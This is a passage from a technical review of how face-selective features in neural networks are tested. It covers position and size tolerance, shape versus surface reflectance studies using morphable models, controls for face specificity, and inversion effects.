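Training can make a network tolerate changes of position and size even when its design does not. Many training programs randomly crop and resize each photograph, so the network has to give the same answer for several positions and sizes. Face recognition models usually receive aligned faces, so their training encourages this tolerance less. Such a model could have a real feature for a person's eyes that works at only one position. If that feature failed a position test, the result would show that it is local, but not that it follows texture.

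Vision transformers usually add position information to each patch. Without it, a transformer that averages its patches at the end would give the same output after any rearrangement of whole patches. Its output would therefore stay the same if an object moved by a whole number of patches on a uniform background, or if the image's patches were scrambled. With position information, tolerance to movement and sensitivity to scrambling both depend on training.

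### An untrained network that passes

Baek and colleagues ran one of the most complete sets of tests on face-selective units, using untrained networks. Their pictures showed faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. The average similarity of pictures within and between categories was comparable, so the faces were not simply a more uniform set.

The share of face-selective units rose from 0.008% in the first convolutional layer to 0.49% in the third and 0.58% in the fifth. Some of these may be false positives, because the researchers accepted any unit with *P* below 0.001 without correcting for the number of tests. Among 43,264 units with no real preference, that threshold would produce about 43 false positives, half of them in favour of faces. The networks had about 250 face-selective units on average, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them.

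On average, the units were about as selective as face-selective neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys. They still appeared when the researchers drew the random weights from a different distribution or changed the spread of the weights to between 5% and 200% of the usual value, so the selectivity does not seem to depend on one particular set of weights.

The units responded less to scrambled faces and texforms of faces than to intact faces, and no more to either than to other objects. The scrambled faces are the weaker control because they belonged to the original set of pictures. If they counted as non-faces when the researchers selected the units, the selection would partly explain the weak response to them. The texforms were not in that set, so they avoid this problem. Together the controls make it unlikely that these units simply pool texture over the face.

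The researchers then moved, resized and rotated both the faces and the objects. Single units kept their preference for faces over a fairly wide range of positions, sizes and angles, similar to that of monkey neurons. Some also tolerated changes of viewpoint, and the units responded less to inverted faces. A simple classifier trained to detect faces from the units' responses at one position, size and angle could still detect them at others. It did about as well with 465 face-selective units as with all 43,264 units in the layer.

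Units with the same filter had different preferences at different places, which complicates the result for position. A shifted face gives a unit the response that one of its neighbours had before, so these differences should limit the unit's tolerance to shifts. Both findings can be true if face-selective positions form clusters, or if a neighbour has the same preference but falls just short of the statistical threshold. It would be useful to know how strong the preference was at each shift, not only whether it remained.

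The units may exist because portraits have a simple layout that varies little from one picture to the next. In a larger test with the 1,000 ImageNet categories, the untrained networks had selective units for 39 of them, including gazanias, daisy-like flowers that also have a simple, consistent layout when seen from above. Categories whose pictures produced tightly clustered responses tended to have more selective units, with a correlation of 0.59.

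Face-selective units appeared without training, but training changed them. After training on 500 categories without recognisable faces, the remaining face-selective units were less selective than those in the untrained network. Training on the original ImageNet also reduced selectivity, while adding the study's own faces to the training set increased it. Even with those faces added, the trained network had fewer face-selective units than the untrained one. The researchers suggest that training sharpens the strongly selective units and removes the weakly selective ones.

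An untrained network also passed these tests, so passing them is not evidence that a trained model has learned about faces, though it may have learned a great deal. Either the tests are too easy or, as Baek and colleagues conclude, a primitive response to faces needs no learning. Either way, researchers need to run an untrained copy of the model through the same tests and report how much better the trained one does.

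A unit could also produce these results by responding to a coarse pattern of light and dark, such as two dark patches above a third, over a range of positions and sizes. This explanation is simple but involves neither a sharp template nor pooled texture. The unit would respond weakly to scrambled faces and strongly to anything with the same coarse pattern. Janini and Cichy's candidate units from an untrained network failed when the comparison objects changed, which suggests that at least some of this selectivity depends on which objects the faces are compared with.

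### A protocol for networks

Position tests should use shifts from a few pixels to at least half the width of the face, including some that are multiples of the network's step size, such as 16 pixels, and some that fall between them. Size tests should run from half to double the standard size, in steps of about a quarter of an octave, and go further if the pictures allow it. Running a pixel template and a V1-like model on the same pictures shows which changes are large enough to matter. If the template still separates faces from objects after a 30% enlargement, a network that does no more than the template may also separate them.

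For a face-selective unit, the transfer ratio compares the preference for faces before and after the change. With *F* and *O* as in the selectivity index, and *F*′ and *O*′ for the same averages after moving or resizing both sets of pictures,

*T* = (*F*′ − *O*′)/(*F* − *O*)

The researcher should measure scrambled faces at every position and size as well. Baek and colleagues compared faces with other objects when they tested tolerance, which leaves open whether the units still depended on arrangement at the new positions. Invented numbers show why this matters:

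| Average response | Standard position | Moved |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 8 | 6.5 |
| Scrambled faces | 5 | 6 |
| Objects | 2 | 2 |

The preference for faces over objects transfers well (4.5/6 = 0.75), but the preference for intact over scrambled faces hardly transfers (0.5/3 = 0.17). This unit's response depends on the arrangement of the face at the standard position but mostly on local parts elsewhere. The ratio for faces and objects alone would not show this difference.

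For an identity feature, the same calculation can use the similarity of embeddings. Suppose same-person pairs average 0.70 and different-person pairs 0.05, a difference of 0.65. If moving one picture in each pair lowers the same-person average to 0.45 and leaves the other at 0.05, the difference falls to 0.40 and the transfer ratio is 0.40/0.65, or about 0.62. Moving both pictures by the same amount would be a weaker test, because a feature that works separately at each position could still match them.

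Effects at the edge of the picture can look like a change in the feature. Convolutional networks usually surround the image with zeros (padding), so a unit near the edge takes in an artificial border. Researchers can guard against this by placing the face on a larger uniform canvas, keeping it well inside the frame, and repeating the test with a different kind of padding. They can also test an empty oval at each position. If the response to the oval changes as much as the response to the face, the unit may be responding to distance from the border.

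Cropping is a bigger problem in face recognition because the face fills the frame. Shifting a 112-pixel picture by 28 pixels pushes a quarter of it out of view. To separate the effect of the missing part from the effect of the shift, the researcher can compare the result with an unshifted face that has the same quarter covered. The shift has to come after alignment, or the alignment software would move the face back before the network received it.

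## Facial shape versus surface reflectance

Moving or enlarging a picture of a face changes neither the shape of the face nor the colouring of the skin, so a feature that tolerates these changes could depend on either. To find out which, researchers have to change one and keep the other fixed. Photographs rarely allow this because two people differ in both, so most of the experiments use synthetic faces.

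### How a morphable model separates the two

A 3D morphable model is built from scans of real heads. The Basel face model, which Jozwik and colleagues used for their similarity judgments, comes from scans of 200 adults. Software fits the same mesh of points to every scan, so each point marks the same place on every face, such as the tip of the nose. Each face then becomes two lists of numbers. The shape list *S* holds the position of every point in three dimensions, and the surface list *T* holds the colour at every point.

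Averaging the lists over all the scans gives an average shape *S*₀ and an average surface *T*₀. Principal component analysis then finds the main patterns in which people differ from the average, separately for each list. One shape component might widen the jaw and lower the brow together, and one surface component might darken the skin and the eyebrows together. Any face is the average plus a weighted sum of these components:

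*S* = *S*₀ + Σᵢ *a*ᵢ *s*ᵢ  and  *T* = *T*₀ + Σⱼ *b*ⱼ *t*ⱼ

The components are *s*ᵢ and *t*ⱼ, and the weights *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ are measured in standard deviations among the scanned people. Suppose the tip of the average nose lies 20 mm in front of the cheeks, and one shape component moves it forward by 1.5 mm per standard deviation. A face with a weight of 2 on that component has its nose tip 23 mm in front of the cheeks, and its colours stay the same. A graphics program can then render the face from any angle and under any light, so the experimenter can set shape, surface, view and lighting separately.

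### The swap test

The most direct experiment combines Anna's facial shape with Beth's surface and tests which of the two the hybrid is recognized as. Andrews, Baseler and Jenkins (2016) tested people with such hybrids of familiar faces in *Contributions of feature shapes and surface cues*. To test a face recognition model, researchers compare the hybrid's embedding with Anna's and Beth's. If the similarity is 0.40 to Anna and 0.60 to Beth, surface influenced the embedding more than shape did. Like any cue-conflict test, this shows which cue has more influence when the two conflict, not how much the model relies on either.

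The answer also depends on how Anna and Beth happen to differ. Let *d*ₛ be the difference between their shapes and *d*ₜ the difference between their surfaces, both in standard deviations. Suppose that the embedding moves by *p* for each unit of shape and by *q* for each unit of surface. The hybrid has Anna's shape, so it differs from her only in surface, at a distance of *q* × *d*ₜ. It differs from Beth only in shape, at a distance of *p* × *d*ₛ. It therefore counts as Anna when

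*q* × *d*ₜ < *p* × *d*ₛ

A model with *p* = *q* = 1 is equally sensitive to shape and surface. If the two women differ by 4 units in shape and 6 in surface, the hybrid lies 6 from Anna and 4 from Beth, and the model seems to rely more on surface. For a pair that differs by 6 in shape and 4 in surface, the same model seems to rely more on shape. Real embeddings do not respond this evenly, but the same problem arises. Averaging over many random pairs helps, because the result describes how the model responds to typical differences between the people in the scans.

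### What a "shape-free" surface still contains

Much of the research on people separates shape from surface in ordinary photographs, without a 3D model. In *A narrow band of image dimensions is critical for face recognition*, Andrews, Rogers and colleagues (2023) marked 82 points, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, on each of 6,100 photographs. They defined shape as the coordinates of these points. They then warped every photograph to move its points to standard positions, and defined texture as the brightness of the pixels in the warped picture.

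Warping standardises the layout of the face but leaves the shading. For a matt surface, the brightness of a patch is roughly

*I* = *ρ* × *L* × cos *θ*

where *ρ* is the share of light that the skin reflects, *L* is the strength of the light, and *θ* is the angle between the light and a line sticking straight out of the skin. A patch of cheek that reflects 60% of the light but is turned 60 degrees away has a brightness of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 times *L*. A darker patch that reflects 30% and faces the light has the same brightness. A hollow cheek therefore leaves a dark area in the warped picture, even though the eyes and mouth have moved to their standard places.

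In macaques, earlier face areas respond to the positions of facial landmarks, and later ones to appearance after alignment. Blauch and Behrmann point out in *Representing faces in 3D* that the later areas could be responding to skin and colouring or to local three-dimensional form. The "appearance" that Raman and Hosoya isolated by warping is ambiguous in the same way.

A 3D morphable model separates shape from reflectance better because it adds the lighting itself, but the separation is still imperfect. The scanner's lighting can leave faint shading in the colours, and if the mesh does not follow the edge of the eyebrows, the model represents a thicker eyebrow as a change of surface. Shape and surface also vary together across real people. For example, *The role of pigmentation in face perception* describes a sex difference in pigmentation that people use to judge whether a face is male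 or female. Since men and women also differ in face shape, a surface map gives some indication of the likely shape.

### Noise in the shape, noise in the surface

*Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) reported the most extreme preference for surface reflectance over shape. The researchers built a face generator from 872 scans. It first accounted for age, sex and ethnicity, then split the remaining variation into components, so they could age a face or change its expression while keeping its identity. They rendered 26 million images of 2,000 invented people and trained a 10-layer ResNet on 60% of the images. On the rest, the network identified the right person more than 99.9% of the time.

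The researchers then took two of the 2,000 people and added random noise to the numbers that defined either their shape or their surface, with the noise 0.8 times the size of those numbers. Across 10,000 noisy versions, the network identified every face with an altered shape, but its accuracy dropped by about 55% when the surface changed. When the researchers raised the shape noise to five times the size of the original numbers, the heads became grotesque, but the network still gave them the original names in 97% of cases for one person and 94% for the other. According to earlier work that the paper cites, people respond the opposite way, seeing a slightly different person when the shape changes but not when the surface does.

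This large difference probably exaggerates how much more the network relied on surface than on shape, because the network had to choose one of 2,000 people. Suppose that a candidate gets 3 points for matching the surface of a face and 2 for matching its shape. If noise destroys the shape of Anna's face, she still gets 3 points for surface. Someone else whose shape resembles the distorted head gets only 2, so the network picks Anna however strong the noise is. If noise destroys her surface instead, she gets 2 points for shape and loses to anyone whose surface resembles the new one. A modest preference for surface could therefore produce perfect accuracy when shape is distorted and frequent errors when surface is distorted.

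Xu and colleagues' analysis shows that shape did have some influence. They measured how the strength of the network's response to the right name varied with the noise. The shape of the jaw line, mouth and forehead affected the response for one person, and the shape of the cheeks affected it for the other. In the layer just below the output, the response to surface stayed much the same as the head turned, while the response to shape changed with the viewing angle. That layer thus contained information about shape, but not in a form that stayed constant for each person. Only two people were tested, so it is hard to say how typical these details are.

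### Shape that a network contains

*Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior* (Daube, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used the same kind of generator but started from human judgments. Fourteen participants each knew four colleagues well. In each trial, they saw six random synthetic faces, chose the one most like a given colleague, and rated the likeness on a six-point scale. There were 1,800 trials for each colleague.

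The researchers trained five networks on about 3 million images. All five had the same encoder, the part that turns an image into an embedding, but they learned different tasks:

- placing images of one person close together and images of different people far apart
- naming 2,004 people
- naming the same people and also classifying six other properties of the image
- rebuilding the input image from the embedding (an autoencoder)
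- rebuilding the frontal view of the face, whatever the angle of the input (a view-invariant autoencoder)

They then fitted linear models to predict each participant's ratings from each network's embeddings, from the shape numbers that generated the faces, or from the surface numbers. The shape numbers predicted the ratings well, but the surface numbers did not predict them. The two autoencoders did about as well as the shape numbers, with the view-invariant one slightly ahead, while the three other networks did worse. The better a network predicted the ratings, the more its predictions overlapped with those from shape.

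A model that summarised the pixels of each image with 512 principal components, and used no deep network, nearly matched the autoencoders. It failed only when the researchers turned the faces 30 degrees to either side and compared the models with the choices of 12 new participants. As with GIST in Jozwik and colleagues' experiment, a simple model was enough to closely fit judgments of frontal faces.

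These results need not contradict Xu and colleagues', because the two studies address different questions. A linear model fitted to people's ratings uses whatever in the embedding helps to predict them. Its success can therefore show that the embedding contains information about shape, but not that the network relies on that information to recognise anyone. A network could do well in Daube and colleagues' experiment and still identify a grotesquely distorted head as the original person. Daube and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings directly from the networks, without fitting weights, but were unsuccessful.

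The finding that surface did not predict the ratings is also weaker evidence about people than it seems. The ratings came from an earlier study by Zhan et al. In a review of that study, Blauch and Behrmann note that the random faces matched the familiar colleagues in age, sex and race, which presumably removed much of the variation in skin that people could have used. They add that some participants had consistent surface patterns of their own, and that changing the surface while holding the shape constant seems to strongly affect who a face looks like.

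### Asking which altered face is closer

Two more recent studies tested networks built for face recognition and got opposite results. Strehle and Tong (2025), in *Face-trained deep neural network shows human-like shape bias in face similarity judgments*, used a morphable model to make sets of three faces, each with a target and two alternatives that differed from it by various amounts in shape or surface. People chose the alternative that looked more like the target. The researchers took the choice of the network, an Inception-ResNet-V1, to be the alternative whose final-layer responses correlated more highly with those to the target.

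When all the faces looked straight ahead, people favoured shape in 70.1% of trials and the network did so in 60.4%, where 50% would mean no preference. When the alternatives were turned by 22.5 degrees, the figures were 60.07% and 58.3%. Human and network biases also correlated, at 0.51 for the frontal faces and 0.46 for the turned ones, which means they shared about 26% and 21% of their variance. Some of this agreement may be trivial, because a large change makes an alternative look less like the target to almost any observer. A plain comparison of pixels would probably also correlate with people's choices to some extent.

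In *Shape vs. Texture*, Plesko, Goldmann and colleagues (2026) ran the swap test on four current face recognition models. They compared the models' responses to faces with the right surface but the wrong shape, and to faces with the right shape but the wrong surface. The models tended to favour surface. A summary by Brno University of Technology gives no figure for the strength of this tendency.

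Plesko and colleagues also covered parts of the face to see which mattered. Recognition by surface depended most on the area around the eyes, while recognition by shape depended more evenly on the whole face. The eye area contains the eyebrows, lashes and iris colour, which a morphable model largely stores in its surface list. A preference for "surface" may therefore be a preference for eyes and eyebrows more than for skin.

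### Faces without a surface

A third approach removes variation in surface reflectance and keeps the shape. In *Comparison of human and marmoset basic-level face categorization based on shape*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2025) rendered one human head and one macaque head in plain grey, varying the angle, size, lighting and background. They showed each picture for a fifth or a quarter of a second and asked people and marmosets (small South American monkeys) which head it showed. To test the networks, they trained a linear classifier on each network's responses to such pictures.

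| | Grey heads | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| People (4) | 91% | – |
| Marmosets (4) | 78% | – |
| ResNet-50, trained on objects | 59% | 92.5% on a similar task with objects |
| VGG-Face, trained on faces | 57% | 98.95% on photographs of faces |

The networks were close to chance (50%) at telling a person from a monkey. Training the classifier on more pictures did not solve the problem. VGG-Face, which was trained on faces, did no better than the network trained on objects.

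The low scores may partly reflect unfamiliar pictures, because the study included upside-down heads, lighting from below and reversed contrast, which are rare in photograph collections. The study also used only two heads.

*Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception*, by Lee, Ying and colleagues (2026), makes unfamiliarity a less convincing explanation. They found that networks fine-tuned on photographs of faces had almost no success on a new task with textureless faces, but networks fine-tuned only on textureless faces coped easily with textured ones. If an unfamiliar kind of picture were enough to make a network fail, the second group should have struggled too.

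Part of this asymmetry is to be expected. A face with colour still has an outline and shading, so most of what a network has learned from grey heads still applies, whereas a grey head lacks the brows, lips and skin that a network trained on photographs has learned to use. However, photographs also contain geometry, and the networks trained on them evidently did not learn enough of it to recognise a face by geometry alone.

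Lee and colleagues then trained networks on coloured, textured faces to recognise both the person and the expression. This reduced the networks' reliance on surface reflectance. Although they were trained on only four people with varying expressions, they generalised to new people better than standard models trained on hundreds. Their mistakes in recognising identity and expression were also more like human mistakes.

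### Why the results disagree

| Study | What the network had learned | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | naming synthetic people | noise in shape or surface | surface matters far more |
| Daube and colleagues | five tasks, synthetic faces | predicting people's ratings | best networks share shape information with people |
| Strehle and Tong | face recognition | choosing the closer of two altered faces | mild preference for shape |
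| Plesko and colleagues | face recognition, four models | swapping shape and surface | preference for surface |
| Jeon and colleagues | faces or objects | grey human or macaque head | close to chance |
| Lee and colleagues | faces in photographs | textureless faces | almost no transfer |

Several of these rows are compatible, because a network can contain information about shape, give it little weight, and fail when shape is all it has. The real conflict is between the results of Strehle and Tong and those of Plesko and colleagues. Both studies asked whether changes in shape or in reflectance matter more to a network trained to recognise faces.

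Training has the best experimental support as a cause of differences between networks, because researchers have changed it and seen the effect. The treatment of facial expressions seems particularly important. Xu and colleagues trained their network to give each person the same name across seven expressions. Expressions change the face's shape but leave its colouring mostly the same, so this probably taught the network to disregard changes of shape. Lee and colleagues trained their networks to tell the expressions apart, and those networks became less dependent on surface reflectance. Daube and colleagues' results also fit this account, because their network that classified other properties besides identity predicted human ratings better than the two that learned only identity.

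The choice of training images also matters. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) compared six networks with similarity judgments from 864 people. The networks shared one architecture but were trained on different tasks and images. On random frontal faces from the Basel model, the networks did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the judgments. On pairs of faces chosen because the networks' predictions differed, networks trained on photographs of faces did better than networks trained for the same task on synthetic faces, even though the test faces were synthetic.

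The networks ranked differently depending on the test faces. On random synthetic faces seen from different angles, the network trained to identify synthetic people beat the one trained on photographs. On random photorealistic faces, the network trained on photographs beat all five others. Guo and colleagues did not measure reliance on shape and surface, but their results make it risky to extend Xu and colleagues' finding to commercial systems, because Xu and colleagues used one generator for both the training and test faces.

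Training explains less about the conflict between Strehle and Tong's results and those of Plesko and colleagues, since all five networks in the two studies were built to recognise real people. The studies may have used different photographs or training methods, but the more likely reason is that a given amount of shape change corresponded to different amounts of surface change in each. As with blurring and shuffling, there is no natural scale for comparing the two kinds of change, such as a millimetre of jaw and a shade of skin.

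A change of one standard deviation in shape may alter many more pixels than a change of one standard deviation in surface, or be much easier to notice, even though both are measured relative to the variation among people. Equal steps on one scale may not look equal either. Jozwik and colleagues found that people are most sensitive to differences at moderate distances in the Basel model, and distinguish poorly among pairs that are very close or very far apart. People also often took moderately different faces to be the same person. The measured preference could therefore depend on the size of the changes, even if the experimenter keeps the ratio of shape change to surface change fixed.

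Xu and colleagues' result is hard to explain by the choice of units alone, because even five times the defining amount of shape noise did less damage than 0.8 times the defining amount of surface noise. Strehle and Tong's 60.4% is much easier to explain that way, because a somewhat larger change in shape, or a smaller one in surface, could bring it below 50%.

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing a network with people on the same pictures, because if the shape changes were unusually small, they were small for both. The studies mostly agree on this comparison. Strehle and Tong's network favoured shape less than people did, by about ten percentage points for frontal faces and two for turned ones. Jeon and colleagues' networks did far worse than people on geometry, and Daube and colleagues' identity networks shared less shape information with people than the autoencoders did. The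 evidence suggests that networks trained to identify people depend less on three-dimensional shape than humans do, at least with unfamiliar or synthetic faces. Researchers cannot say in general whether such networks favour surface over shape in absolute terms until they fix a scale for comparing the two.

To settle the narrower conflict, researchers could test the four models and Strehle and Tong's network on one set of faces in which shape and reflectance changes both range from small to large. For each network, they would find which sizes of shape and reflectance change have equal effects. Measuring the same thing in people would give a reference that does not depend on the morphable model's units.

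### Whether reliance on surface is a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer but isn't part of what the task is meant to measure. The wall behind Anna is a shortcut, but it is much less clear that her freckles are. Her skin, brows and lips are part of her, so anyone who recognises her by them has recognised Anna. On this view, even a network that relied entirely on reflectance would have full identity features, provided that those features stayed consistent across photographs of her.

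Research on people supports this view. Andrews and colleagues review evidence that people recognise familiar faces almost as well when the texture appears on a standard layout or the picture is stretched. Line drawings, which keep the layout but lose the surface, are usually not enough for recognition. The distances between features also change when a person turns their head or changes expression, and can vary as much within one person as between people.

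Some of this evidence has the weakness described earlier, because a picture warped to a standard layout keeps the shading that reveals three-dimensional form. Evidence from reversed contrast has a similar problem, because the reversal changes shading as well as pigmentation. People recognise faces poorly in photographic negatives, and researchers often attribute this to the changed pigmentation, since the outlines stay in place. But Jeon and colleagues found that reversing the contrast also made plain grey heads harder to classify, and that the effect was larger for the heads than for grey objects. Those heads had no pigmentation to change, so some of the difficulty must come from disrupted shading. People clearly use surface cues, but the cues these studies call "surface" include some information about shape.

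People may also have no fixed preference for shape or surface cues. *The role of the eye region for familiar face recognition* found that people could combine the eye region with either distorted surface cues or coarse shape, depending on which was available in the picture. If a network's features did the same, a single percentage for its reliance on shape or surface would depend as much on the test pictures as on the network.

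The argument for treating surface reflectance as a shortcut is that it changes easily. Foundation covers freckles, dye changes eyebrows, and skin tans and ages. A camera's colour balance can shift every skin tone. An adult's facial bones change slowly, so a feature that follows their shape should last longer and be harder to fool. *Face recognition shape versus texture*, an older comparison of hand-designed methods, found that texture features were very sensitive to realistic lighting changes, while a shape descriptor gave promising results.

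Loss of detail can be just as damaging. In *Using Psychophysical Methods to Understand Mechanisms of Face Identification*, Xu, Garrod and colleagues tested a 10-layer ResNet trained in much the same way as the one in the noise experiment. Its accuracy on frontal faces was 97% without the finest band of detail, but only 16% without the two finest. A distant or badly focused camera removes the same kind of detail. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from lost shape information, since blur weakens both shape and texture.

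The argument from stability applies less well to facial shape as a whole than to bone, because weight, expression and camera distance all change the shape that appears in a photograph. Designers have good reason to base a security system on geometry if it must recognise people despite make-up, but surface reflectance may work better if their expressions vary.

Both sides also tend to treat surface as one thing, although a photograph mixes the face's reflectance with the light falling on it. To separate the useful variation from the rest, Andrews and colleagues ranked components of shape and texture by how much of the variation among their photographs each explained, then removed groups of components from pictures of celebrities. Removing the earliest components, which tend to reflect lighting and viewpoint, made the celebrities easier to recognise. Removing intermediate components made recognition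 harder, and removing only later ones made no difference. Similarity between images also predicted the output of VGG-Face only after the researchers left out the early components. Because they removed components of shape and texture together, the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit came from surface.

It therefore seems reasonable to call a feature's reliance on surface appearance a shortcut when the feature depends on lighting, make-up or the camera, but not when it depends on the person's own colouring. However, if the claim is that a feature represents the geometry of a face, even real freckles are a rival explanation for its response.

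A researcher can separate these cases with a morphable model. They render Anna's face, move the lamp, render it again, and measure how similar the two images' embeddings are. Then they return the lamp to its first position, replace Anna's surface reflectance with Beth's, and compare the new embedding with the original. If the new lighting gives a similarity of 0.50 and the new reflectance gives 0.75, the embedding depends more on the light than on the skin. If the figures are 0.90 and 0.55, the embedding depends more on the skin, as an identity feature should.

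## What makes a feature specific to faces

Swapping one person's skin for another's shows which differences between faces a feature responds to, but not whether it responds only to faces. For example, a unit could add up scores for how round an object is, how symmetrical it is and how many dark spots it has.

| Picture | Roundness | Symmetry | Dark spots | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
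| Shirt button | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Bottle | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Chair | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Shoe | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the test objects are bottles, chairs and shoes, the average response to them is 2 and the selectivity index is 0.6. If a tenth of the objects were buttons, the average would rise to 2.6 and the index would fall to 0.51, still well above the usual threshold of 1/3. The unit also tolerates changes in position and size, and shuffling the face reduces its response because it breaks up the outline and the symmetry.

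This unit is face-selective because it responds more to faces than to the other test images, but it is not face-specific because it responds to properties that buttons also have. Harvard's *Face Neurons Encode More Than Just Faces* illustrates the distinction with an imaginary "tennis neuron". A neuron for the category of tennis would respond to a racket and a ball but not to a lemon, even though a lemon looks more like the ball than the racket does.

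### Predicting the response to faces from other pictures

A feature is face-specific only if its responses to faces do not follow from its tuning to everything else. To test this, a researcher describes each picture by a list of numbers **f**, usually taken from a layer of a network, and finds the weights **c** that best reproduce the feature's responses to non-face pictures:

*r* = **c** · **f**

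The researcher then applies the same weights to faces. For the unit in the table, the bottle, chair and shoe are enough to show that each property has a weight of 1. Those weights predict a response of 8 to the portrait, so the unit can respond strongly to faces without treating them differently from other objects.

The weights can correctly predict a feature's response to the average face and still be wrong about how it responds to differences between faces. If Anna's face scores 3 for roundness and Beth's scores 2, the weights predict a response of 8 to Anna and 7 to Beth. A feature that gave 7 for Anna and 8 for Beth would match the predicted average but reverse the order of the two faces. Its tuning to objects would predict its selectivity for faces, but not its stronger response to Beth than to Anna.

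In a network, a direction in a layer is a weighted sum of that layer's responses, so if **f** comes from the same layer, it will always predict the direction, given enough pictures to fit the weights. The test is informative only if **f** comes from an earlier layer or another network. A failed prediction is also ambiguous, because weights fitted on one kind of picture may give poor predictions for any very different kind. Researchers can check for this by fitting the weights on pictures of furniture, for example, and testing how well they predict responses to vehicles.

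If a unit doesn't respond to any non-face picture, there are no non-face responses to fit. The lack of response would be good evidence that the unit is specific to faces if the pictures included plenty of objects that resemble faces, such as buttons, clock faces and plug sockets.

### What each control rules out

Researchers also test features with altered faces and carefully chosen objects. A face-specific feature should respond much less to matched objects, upside-down faces and contrast-reversed faces than to normal faces, but it should keep responding to two-tone faces and face-like objects.

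| Control | Explanation that passing excludes | Explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Matched non-face objects | the matched property, such as colour or size | any property that nobody matched |
| Upside-down faces | brightness histogram, amplitude spectrum | fixed template, lighting from above |
| Contrast-reversed faces | outline, amount of detail | dark spots, shading, skin colour |
| Two-tone (Mooney) faces | skin texture, colour, gradual shading | coarse dark patches in the right places |
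| Face-like objects | skin, hair | separate parts, such as two dark discs |

Turning a picture by 180 degrees moves every pixel from (*x*, *y*) to (−*x*, −*y*), measured from the centre. Every pixel keeps its brightness, so the histogram stays the same. Each grating in the picture changes from *A* cos[2π(*ux* + *vy*)/*n* + φ] to

*A* cos[−2π(*ux* + *vy*)/*n* + φ] = *A* cos[2π(*ux* + *vy*)/*n* − φ]

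because an angle and its negative have the same cosine. The phase changes sign, but the amplitude *A* stays the same at every frequency and orientation. If a feature responds less to the turned face, neither the histogram nor the amplitude spectrum can be the reason. *Perceptual shape sensitivity to upright and inverted faces* gives this similar low-level composition as the main advantage of inverted faces, which also lets researchers make identical shape changes in both orientations.

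Flipping a picture top to bottom differs slightly from rotating it 180 degrees, because a flip makes left-leaning gratings lean right. Both methods change GIST, because they move the detail around the eyes to a lower row of the grid. They can also change texture statistics from a trained network, since a filter that responds to lashes above a dark disc won't respond when the lashes are below it. Both also make the light seem to come from below.

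A fixed template fails on the turned face as well, which is the main weakness of the test. Take the strip of eyes from the earlier example (−2, +1, −2) and add a row beneath it with a dark mouth in the middle (0, −1, 0):

| Unit | Upright | Turned 180° | Contrast reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Energy unit | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sliding template | 10 | 9 | 4 |

The energy unit responds the same way to all three pictures, while the fixed template responds only to the normal one. The sliding template depends on arrangement, but its response drops by only one point when the face is upside down, because a pair of eyes looks much the same either way up. A small drop therefore doesn't prove that a feature is insensitive to arrangement.

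*Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* describes a measure for whole layers that avoids part of this problem. It uses the Thatcher effect: if someone turns the eyes and mouth upside down within a face, the result looks grotesque when the face is upright but nearly normal when the whole face is inverted. With *d* for the distance between a layer's responses to the normal and altered faces, the Thatcher index is

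(*d* upright − *d* inverted) / (*d* upright + *d* inverted)

Distances of 0.6 and 0.3 give an index of 0.33. A layer that only copied the pixels would have an index of zero, because turning both pictures leaves the differences between their pixels unchanged. A single template can still have a nonzero index, because it can weight the eye region heavily and so detect the change only when the eyes are in their usual place.

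Contrast reversal replaces each pixel value *X* with 255 − *X*. This preserves the location of edges and the amplitude of every grating, apart from the overall mean. But it mirrors the histogram, so a researcher who wants to rule out brightness has to match the histogram separately. The button detector would respond less to a reversed face because the face's dark spots have become light, so it could pass this test without being face-specific.

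A Mooney face is a photograph of a face reduced to only black and white pixels. Setting the cut-off at each picture's median brightness makes half the pixels black and half white, so every picture has the same histogram. The conversion merges shadows with the eyes and hair and removes fine skin texture. A feature that still responds to Mooney faces therefore does not need that texture, but one that stops responding may have needed the grey levels that were also lost.

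### Inversion effects for cars

People recognise upside-down faces much worse than upright ones, and the loss is larger than for most objects. Psychologists have long treated this inversion effect as a sign that faces receive special processing. In *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested whether the effect could instead result from learning to tell faces apart.

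Convolutional networks trained to recognise people showed the effect, but networks trained on objects did not, even when researchers also trained them to detect faces and matched the number of faces they saw. The effect seems to depend on learning to tell one face from another, since seeing many faces was not enough to produce it.

The researchers then trained a network to distinguish cars, and it did worse on upside-down cars than on upright ones. Networks trained on upside-down faces did better on upside-down faces than on upright ones. An inversion effect thus comes from learning to make fine distinctions among things seen in one orientation. It shows that a face network has adapted to upright faces, but it is not evidence of a kind of computation used only for faces.

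Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026), in *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, found that the inversion effect grew as networks got more experience with upright faces. *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* reports no inversion effect in an AlexNet trained on images without faces. One explanation for the effect in people is that the brain processes inverted faces as objects, but brain scans are hard to interpret because the face and object systems interact. Tian, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *The Face Inversion Effect in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, therefore examined the question in VGG-Face, a face-identification network with no separate object system.

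Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*. They froze all but the last layer of five networks trained on objects, then trained that layer to separate about 12,900 pictures of faces from a similar number of pictures of objects. All five networks exceeded 97% accuracy on new pictures. Turning 300 new faces upside down lowered their accuracy by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points, but none did significantly worse on upside-down objects.

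Zhao and colleagues measured how well a network tells faces from objects, whereas Dobs and colleagues measured how well it tells people apart. Zhao and colleagues also trained their last layer on photographs in which faces are mostly upright, so it may have given weight to features that work best on upright faces. The effect shows that object features can support an orientation-dependent face detector, but not that the object network had one before the last layer was trained.

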